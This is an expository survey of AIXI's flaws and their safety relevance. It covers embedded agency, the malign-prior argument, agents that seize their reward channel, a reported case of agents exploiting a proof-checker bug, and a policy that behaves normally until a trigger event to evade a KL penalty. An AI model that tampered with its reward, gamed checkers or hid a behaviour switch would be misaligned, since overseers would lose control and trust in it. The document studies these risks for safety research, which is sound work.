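The anvil problem is critics' prediction that a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what would happen. Contrary to a common explanation of the problem, AIXI gives its own destruction a nonzero probability, because its mixture includes programs that send percepts for a while and then stop. Under the usual definition of value, the reward is zero forever after that. The mixture also includes programs in which the robot's motors stop obeying AIXI once the computer is crushed.

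AIXI's ordinary experience does not favour these programs. Suppose a program needs 20 extra bits to specify that crushing one particular box disconnects the motors. Until the anvil falls, the program makes the same predictions with or without those bits, so AIXI gives the disconnection a probability of only about one in a million. AIXI also cannot consider the true explanation, that the box computes its choices, because all its hypotheses treat actions as coming from outside the environment. As AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course tends to zero whatever the true chance is, although it may still expect death from actions it has not tried.

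Another complaint is that AIXI cannot foresee changes to its own code or memory. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. Suppose turning right in one room gives a reward of 1, turning left gives 0, and radiation reverses half of the robot's turns. Entering the room then gives 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 from a job in the corridor. But if the history records the turns the robot actually made, AIXI learns that right turns always give 1, so it keeps going back to the room, each time planning to turn right.

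The third complaint is that AIXI ignores the limits and side effects of its own computation. In a game devised by Nate Soares, a box lets each agent take one prize. An agent could get all ten by cracking a code, but this takes so much computation that the agent heats up, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects the heat. Soares argues that AIXI could not understand the danger. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI would learn about the heat from experience if it could choose which computations to run, and that the game is unfair to an agent with no such choice. But he no longer thinks the theory of AIXI can directly address limits on computation. An agent with unlimited computing power never needs a calculator or a notepad, so the theory does not explain when a limited agent should use one.

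Radiation could corrupt the actions of even an agent with unlimited computing power. Wyeth therefore treats this corruption as a different kind of problem, involving side-channels, which are ways the world affects the agent other than through its percepts.

### Letting the environment run the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. The first moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each time step, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns the version that will actually run, which may be different. No agent can then succeed in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1.

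They then let the environment perform the agent's computations as well. Actions and observations disappear as separate things, leaving only a sequence of agent states $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$ with the value

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability that the world turns the earlier states into $\pi_t$, $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ is a discount weight. The optimal agent is the initial program of at most $l$ bits with the highest value:

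$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l} V(\pi_1)$$

This definition has a single maximum, at the start, because the programmers choose the initial program and the laws of the world determine the rest. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every future step, because AIXI will choose again at each one.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the best agent might have to detect them and defend itself. A $10\times10$ square has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible starting patterns. The definition ranks them all but provides no method for finding a good one. The highest-ranked pattern need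 not represent the utility function or do anything recognisable as planning.

In the real world we cannot even determine the ranking, because it depends on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. Bill Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the framework offers no way to calculate $\rho$, since it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

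MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's work on self-reference, describes Orseau and Ring's framework as a better fit for the real world than the traditional one. It also warns that an agent that sees its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment may run into problems of self-reference, such as the procrastination paradox. Orseau and Ring avoid such problems by evaluating each program from outside. The best program handles self-reference as well as its world requires, but whoever has to write that program still faces these problems.

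### Treating actions as evidence

In one of his 28 problems, Hutter suggests a smaller change: treat the agent's actions as random variables and let the universal prior $M$ cover them along with the percepts. Each hypothesis then describes a whole universe, including the agent's actions. In a version from Hutter's 2005 book, the agent also took its planned future actions into account when predicting the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter report that this version does not satisfy the mathematical conditions for an environment.

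They study a more direct version called joint AIXI. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it gives the percept $e$ the probability

$$\xi_{\text{joint}}(e\mid h,a) := \frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}$$

and it plans as if these probabilities described an ordinary environment. Because the action appears in the denominator, taking it changes the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose two universes are equally likely. In one, both levers give a reward of 1 and the agent pulls lever A 90 per cent of the time. In the other, both levers give 0 and it pulls A 10 per cent of the time. Joint AIXI values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, because pulling A is evidence that it is in the better universe. AIXI values both levers at 0.5. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed, also predicts its own actions, but it treats them as independent of the environment and so agrees with AIXI here.

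*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that agents which use their actions as evidence may be even more vulnerable to dogmatic beliefs. Such an agent can believe that departing from its current policy in any way would be strong evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. For any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs of this kind make that policy the agent's best response.

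### What joint AIXI can fail to learn

The usual convergence theorems do not apply to joint AIXI, because its own actions are so hard to compute that its hypotheses may not include its interaction with the environment. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case and asked whether joint AIXI would still learn to predict the percepts if an adversary chose the actions.

It can fail in almost the simplest environment possible. The agent chooses 0 or 1, observes nothing, and receives a reward equal to its choice. The history is then a sequence of repeated bits, like the partial pattern that $M$ can fail to learn without normalisation. So for some uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct reward a probability that is below 1 by at least a fixed amount. Multiplying the probabilities of the correct rewards gives

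$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\xi_{\text{joint}}(r_t=a_t\mid h_{<t},a_t)\ \to\ 0$$

If the correct reward had a probability of 0.9 on each of these occasions, the product would fall below 0.01 after 44 of them. The corresponding product for AIXI never falls below the weight of the hypothesis "the reward equals the action". Joint AIXI's predictions therefore do not dominate AIXI's, and the guarantee that AIXI learns comes from dominance. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's predictions do not dominate joint AIXI's either.

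As with other partial patterns, silent programs account for most of the lost probability, so joint AIXI would keep overestimating the chance that its life is about to end.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised version learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the adversary chooses, provided the percepts never stop. In such an environment, a program can calculate each percept from the history and the latest action, so the percepts form a partial pattern and the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues applies. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments, but the question is open. They would also like proofs of fast convergence, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since proved a lower bound for repeated bits that rules out a finite total error in the worst case.

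These failures occur when an adversary chooses the sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. The best policy in the example is to choose 1 every time, which would produce an endless run of ones that $M$ learns to predict. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention another mixture, which turns each hypothesis about a whole universe into an environment before averaging. It updates each hypothesis's weight based only on how well it predicts percepts. In the example with two levers, pulling A would leave the two universes equally likely. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's, so it avoids the failure with repeated bits. Wyeth and Hutter do not analyse an agent that uses it.

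### A repair for the anvil problem

Wyeth and Hutter have also devised a version of AIXI, which Wyeth calls hardened AIXI, that can learn about the irradiated room. It differs from the usual version only in how it behaves "off-policy", after a history that contains actions AIXI would not have chosen. The usual version takes the recorded actions as given. Hardened AIXI ignores them, uses the percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at every earlier step, and treats those choices as its real actions. In the example, it works out that it chose to turn right every time and that only half of those choices gave a reward. It therefore values the room at 0.5 and takes the job in the corridor.

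Let $f$ be the rule by which the world corrupts actions, and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the intended actions, applies $f$ to them and then behaves like the true environment $\mu$. Wyeth proved that

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\text{hardened AIXI}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\text{AIXI}}$$

Hardened AIXI with corrupted actions therefore does exactly as well as AIXI would if the corruption were part of the environment. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is among AIXI's hypotheses, and the agent can learn about it as it would any other computable environment. Orseau and Ring had written that AIXI cannot predict changes to its code even in principle. Hardened AIXI still cannot describe them as changes to itself, but it can predict their effect on its actions. The theorem does not cover damage to memory, because it assumes that the agent remembers its percepts correctly and recalculates its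 choices perfectly.

To prevent the robot from dropping the anvil, engineers would first interfere with its computer in harmless ways and let it observe the results. This would provide evidence for the extra 20 bits in the earlier example. The robot could learn that physically interfering with its computer changes its actions, and infer that an anvil would change them permanently. This part of the argument is informal. It assumes that the agent generalises from mild interference to destruction, and that the engineers can demonstrate enough before the agent can harm itself. A practical version of the agent would also improve as it gained computing power. It might then mistake its earlier, poorer decisions for corrupted ones and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this would happen.

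Wyeth has since proposed another agent, self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts together using a reflective oracle. It plans only one step ahead, so it does not assume that it will control its later actions, and it can learn about corruption without recalculating its past. He published a proof that this agent is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it will keep following its own policy. He later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

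### How serious are the flaws?

Wyeth originally claimed to rebut nearly all objections to AIXI, but he now calls that claim "a drastic overstatement". In the current version of his replies, *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI*, he accepts that many criticisms are roughly correct but finds them too informal to show exactly when AIXI fails. He expects that a small modification could deal with embeddedness. He argues that people survived despite believing for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies. He adds that standard language model training does not address embeddedness either.

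The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because pain protects people whatever they believe about the mind. Those who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. Wyeth agrees that pain was probably evolution's solution, and engineers could similarly lower the reward when a robot is at risk of damage. But the engineers would have to know what needs protecting, and they cannot get that from the theory. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox grants that the missing self-model can be seen as a mere detail left out of an abstraction, but considers a self-model essential for researchers who want to understand how an AI could analyse and modify itself.

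Soares describes a case where the agent's code matters directly: a mind reader will make a deal only with an agent whose code shows that it will keep its promise. AIXI has no concept of anyone reading its code, so it could not deliberately run a program to make its promise credible. Wyeth replies that such situations almost never arise, and that a person in a brain scanner could not control individual neurons either. He suggests letting a practical agent choose some of its own computations, much as people direct their attention. He concedes that the original AIXI model does not account for self-improvement.

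### What would an optimal embedded agent be?

Theorems about computability imply that AIXI is not in its own class of environments, and joint AIXI's failure with repeated bits is also a theorem. The prediction that AIXI would destroy its own computer is still informal, as are the claims about heat and mind readers. One reason is that no computer can run AIXI, so a theorem would have to concern a particular approximation and specify how its hardware is connected to the rest of the world. Different choices could lead to different results.

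Researchers also have no accepted definition of an optimal embedded agent to compare AIXI with. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, but Bayes-optimality compares only policies. Two embedded programs with the same policy can get different rewards if one runs hotter or has code that others can read. Orseau and Ring's definition accounts for this by ranking programs instead of policies. Wyeth objects that when such details dominate, choosing the program is an engineering problem, and he does not expect a clean general theory of it.

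*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes a more limited approach and lists conditions that a good theory should meet. These essentially require a grain of truth for agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes and include every computable universe. Reflective oracles make it possible to meet all the conditions. By design, however, the conditions do not cover agents that modify themselves or that the environment modifies, so they do not address the anvil or the radiation.

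Wyeth's test for a theory of embedded agency is whether its agent comes to behave like AIXI when the agent really is separate from the world. Joint AIXI has passed only part of this test, with a proof that its normalised version learns to predict deterministic environments. The proof for self-reflective AIXI still has a gap.

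## Which of these problems matter for the safety of advanced AI?

The flaws described so far belong to an ideal agent that no one can build, so how much they matter for safety depends partly on how closely future AI systems resemble it.

### Will advanced AI resemble AIXI?

Wyeth thinks advanced AI will resemble AIXI, at least in structure. A very capable system has to act in a world it only partly understands. If it does this by Bayesian reasoning, it needs a utility function and a prior broad enough to cover the real world, and an agent with both looks much like AIXI. Wyeth accepts that AIXI is a poor model of an embedded system, but he would rather modify it than start again. He compares it to the Riemann integral, which was an important precursor of the more general Lebesgue integral.

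*From AGI to ASI* makes a similar argument from machine learning. Training a large language model means reducing its prediction error on an enormous body of text, which can be seen as a limited form of Solomonoff induction. Self-AIXI and AIQI suggest that a good enough predictor could handle most of what an agent has to do, so adding planning to such a model might bring it closer to AIXI. A fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised learner may do better than AIXI on a narrow set of tasks.

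The same work concedes that these arguments are "neither complete nor conclusive" and that the theory has not driven modern AI. A theoretical limit can also be uninformative in practice. A superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the game tree is too large, but it could still beat every human player. Similarly, a flaw that comes from unlimited computation might never appear in a system with limited computation.

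A trained network also does not weigh programs by their length. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, stresses that training data fix a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. On other inputs, its behaviour depends on inductive biases, which come from the architecture, the training method and other design choices. AIXI's behaviour in new situations similarly depends on its prior, but theorems about the universal prior may not hold for a network's biases.

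Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, found a partial link between the two. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks, measures a model's complexity by its learning coefficient $\lambda$. In ordinary models $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, but it can be much smaller if many parameter settings give the same predictions. For $n$ independent samples $X^n$ and a broad class of computable models, they proved that

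$$-\log M(X^n)-n\hat L\ \le\ \lambda\log n+O(1)$$

Here $\hat L$ is the average loss of the best parameter setting on the samples, and the $O(1)$ term stays bounded with high probability. The proof constructs a single program that picks a random region of the parameter space and narrows it as it prints data. Using the centre of the region instead of an exact parameter changes the log-probability at step $t$ by at most $1/t^2$, so the total change is at most $\pi^2/6$. After a million samples, the term $\lambda\log n$ is about 690 for $\lambda=50$ and 6,900 for $\lambda=500$. The universal prior therefore favours models that are simple in this second sense too. However, the theorem concerns Bayesian learning, while networks learn by gradient descent.

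The safety arguments that follow rely on different parts of the theory, so some could be right even if AIXI is a poor model overall.

### Could simulated agents manipulate the universal prior?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that some hypotheses in the universal prior contain intelligent beings who would try to manipulate its predictions. Wyeth restates the argument with two imaginary universes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). In Predictoria, someone relies on the universal prior for important decisions. Adversaria has simple laws of physics and a civilisation that wants to influence other universes.

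1. A program for the true world has to specify Predictoria's physics and then the place where the data come from. This location can take many bits, because the data could have come from inside a star or a dust cloud instead of a robot's camera.
2. Adversaria's civilisation simulates universes like Predictoria, but only from the viewpoint of important decision-makers. A program that runs Adversaria and prints the data from one of these simulations saves most of the bits for the location.
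3. The saving could be larger than the cost of describing Adversaria. If the true program takes 500 bits and the roundabout one takes 480, the roundabout one has about a million times the weight.
4. The simulators reproduce the real data until a crucial moment and then change what happens next. Forecasts for that moment depend on what they choose, which gives them influence over the decision.

Solomonoff's bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, and a single bad forecast may do serious harm if it leads to an irreversible decision. Wyeth adds that a full hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. Moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, as do the easily described numbers of emeralds at which $M$ assigns a higher probability to a change of colour. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that nobody is interfering, though this could take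 many years.

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought that if the universal prior gives serious weight to simulations, we should too. He changed his mind in part because Solomonoff's predictor does not expect to be running on a computer. It may assign its own viewpoint such a low probability that it gives weight to strange explanations. He still sees many obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly quickly and have huge computing resources. Its civilisation must care about influencing other universes, and may also have to coordinate with rivals in them. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and notes that any real robot would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.

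Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks approximations are vulnerable too. In her view, the danger applies to any reasoner that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out which universes would contain simulators. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also holds that the argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. If so, a better reference machine would not remove the problem. Embeddedness would be the more relevant open problem, because a predictor that described the physical world first, and itself as a part of it, might not treat its own viewpoint as so improbable. The argument remains informal, and a commenter on Wyeth's post expects that any attempt to turn it into a theorem would run into one of Wyeth's obstacles or a new one.

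### Agents that take control of their reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from an agent's uncertainty about what its reward depends on. Suppose an operator inspects a room and types in a score for its cleanliness, which becomes the agent's reward. The reward might depend on how clean the room is, or only on the number entered. If the operator has always scored the room accurately, the data fit both hypotheses equally well.

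A reward-maximiser has a reason to find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose the two are equally likely and cleaning earns 0.8 per step. Entering a score itself would earn the agent 1 per step if only the number matters, and 0 otherwise. One attempt risks losing 0.8 once but may gain 0.2 on every step from then on, so it is worthwhile if more than four steps remain. The attempt succeeds because the reward does depend on the number. Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people.

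The agent would then have an incentive to keep control of its reward and stop anyone from taking it back. Cohen and colleagues conclude, subject to two assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave too little for growing food (University of Oxford, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*). In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying one would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. Hutter was less worried about this in 2012.

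One objection is that trained models may not pursue reward at all, which Cohen discusses in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but ordinary training uses reward to adjust a network's weights, and the finished network might have learned to clean rooms without any concept of reward.

There is some evidence that trained systems exploit faulty scoring. *From AGI to ASI* describes a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. But several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, which is hard to explain if all the agents cared only about their scores.

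### Is it enough to stay close to an imitator?

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then train it further with rewards. To prevent strange behaviour, they penalise the model for moving too far from the original imitator. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra surprise of someone who uses the imitator to predict the new model's actions.

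Michael Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that this constraint can fail if the imitator is a Bayesian mixture with a universal prior. The reason is dominance, the same property that makes Solomonoff's method work. The imitator $\xi$ averages over possible policies for the human. If some policy $\pi$ has weight $w$ in this average, then an agent that follows $\pi$ has a total divergence of at most

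$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \log_2\frac1w$$

bits, however long it runs.

Let $\pi$ be the policy "act like a normal person until event $E$, then collect as much reward as possible". If $E$ has never happened, the imitator's data cannot be evidence against this policy, just as green emeralds seen so far cannot be evidence against "grue". If the switch takes 30 bits to describe, the agent can change its behaviour completely after $E$ for a total penalty of about 30 bits, or 0.003 bits per word over 10,000 words. The agent may also be able to cause an unprecedented event itself.

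The theorem is about an ideal imitator, and the language models of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned one with rewards and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice. They suggest a more cautious imitator, which acts only in ways consistent with every sufficiently plausible model of the human and otherwise asks for help. Like the Mentee agent, it needs a trustworthy person to ask.

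### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda treats AIXI's failures as problems to fix. It aims for a mathematical theory of agents strong enough to prove that a particular design is safe. The first requirement is a prior that favours simple worlds, as the universal prior does, but that a computer can use.

The agenda also looks for guarantees that hold in worlds with traps. Even without traps, an agent's regret cannot in general stay proportional to the complexity of its world, the way a predictor's errors do in Solomonoff's bound. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent gets a reward only when it enters a 30-bit password, and it can try as often as it likes. A predictor that watched someone else enter the password would need only about 30 extra bits of surprise to learn it. The agent would need about 500 million attempts on average, because each failure rules out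 only one password.

The real world is also more complex than any hypothesis a computer can use. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second bit copies the bit before it, with no restriction on the others. The agent then plans for the worst case that the hypothesis allows, much as Wyeth and Hutter's agent does when it treats missing probability as ignorance. Kosoy also sees the theorem on partial patterns by Lattimore and colleagues as a possible starting point, although Bauwens and Kuznetsov's lower bound limits how strong the theorem's guarantee can be.

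Kosoy, like Wyeth, also wants agents to have goals about the world, such as reducing the number of people with malaria, and not just about their own observations. An agent with such a goal would gain nothing by typing in its own score, if someone could specify the goal correctly.

AISI has adopted several of these questions, though most of its agenda concerns neural networks and how they train. It asks for a computable prior that favours simplicity and allows efficient planning, so that safety proofs can apply to real systems rather than to Solomonoff's predictor. It also asks for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even when the environment contains traps and is not among the algorithm's hypotheses. No algorithm can do this in every environment, because regret grows in proportion to time in the room with two doors. A solution will have to limit the traps, provide outside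 help or compare the agent with something weaker than the best policy.

### Which problems come first?

Hutter put the grain of truth and natural machine problems at the top in 2009, but he ranked problems by their importance to the theory, not to safety. Wyeth gives priority to general utility functions and to exactly how uncomputable AIXI and its approximations are, since the degree of uncomputability affects how such agents can reason about themselves. He does not consider safe self-improvement essential, because an aligned superintelligence could work it out. The MIRI researchers who studied the Löbian obstacle treated it as central.

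Kosoy puts more weight on computing limits, traps and worlds outside the hypothesis class. She is not satisfied with the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem, because it works only if all the agents share an oracle. *From AGI to ASI* says the 2025 work on embedded universal agents addressed both embeddedness and the problem of agents that model each other. But that work excludes agents that the environment can modify, and AISI still lists such agents as an open problem.

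Of these problems, traps are the most likely to matter for real systems. The two-door example assumes neither a universal prior nor unlimited computation, and it applies to any learner that can make an irreversible mistake. The argument about reward also relies on little of the theory, but it applies only to agents that plan to obtain reward. The argument about a manipulated prior requires far more assumptions. AIXI's exact level of uncomputability matters only indirectly, because real systems are all computable.

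### Can AI provers help?

AI systems settled several famous conjectures in 2026. In November, Scott Aaronson announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that AI had proved a conjecture he helped pose about the limits of quantum speed-ups. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. No one seems to have published a report of trying such a system on any of Hutter's 28 problems.

Several of the remaining questions look suitable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov ask whether a polynomial bound holds for errors on partial patterns. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether some dominant semimeasure that is not a mixture converges on every random sequence. Both questions are stated precisely, and a proof or a counterexample would settle either one.

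Provers can help less with natural machines, optimality and embedded agents, because researchers haven't agreed on what to prove. They could still speed up Hutter's method of proposing a definition and testing it. Hutter knew in 2009 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but he and Leike didn't show until 2015 that every other policy is too. The argument is short, and a prover might have found it soon after someone posed the question. Researchers would still have had to choose a different definition of optimality. A prover could also show that some machine meets a proposed definition of "natural", but researchers would have to judge whether the definition excludes dogmatic machines for a good reason.
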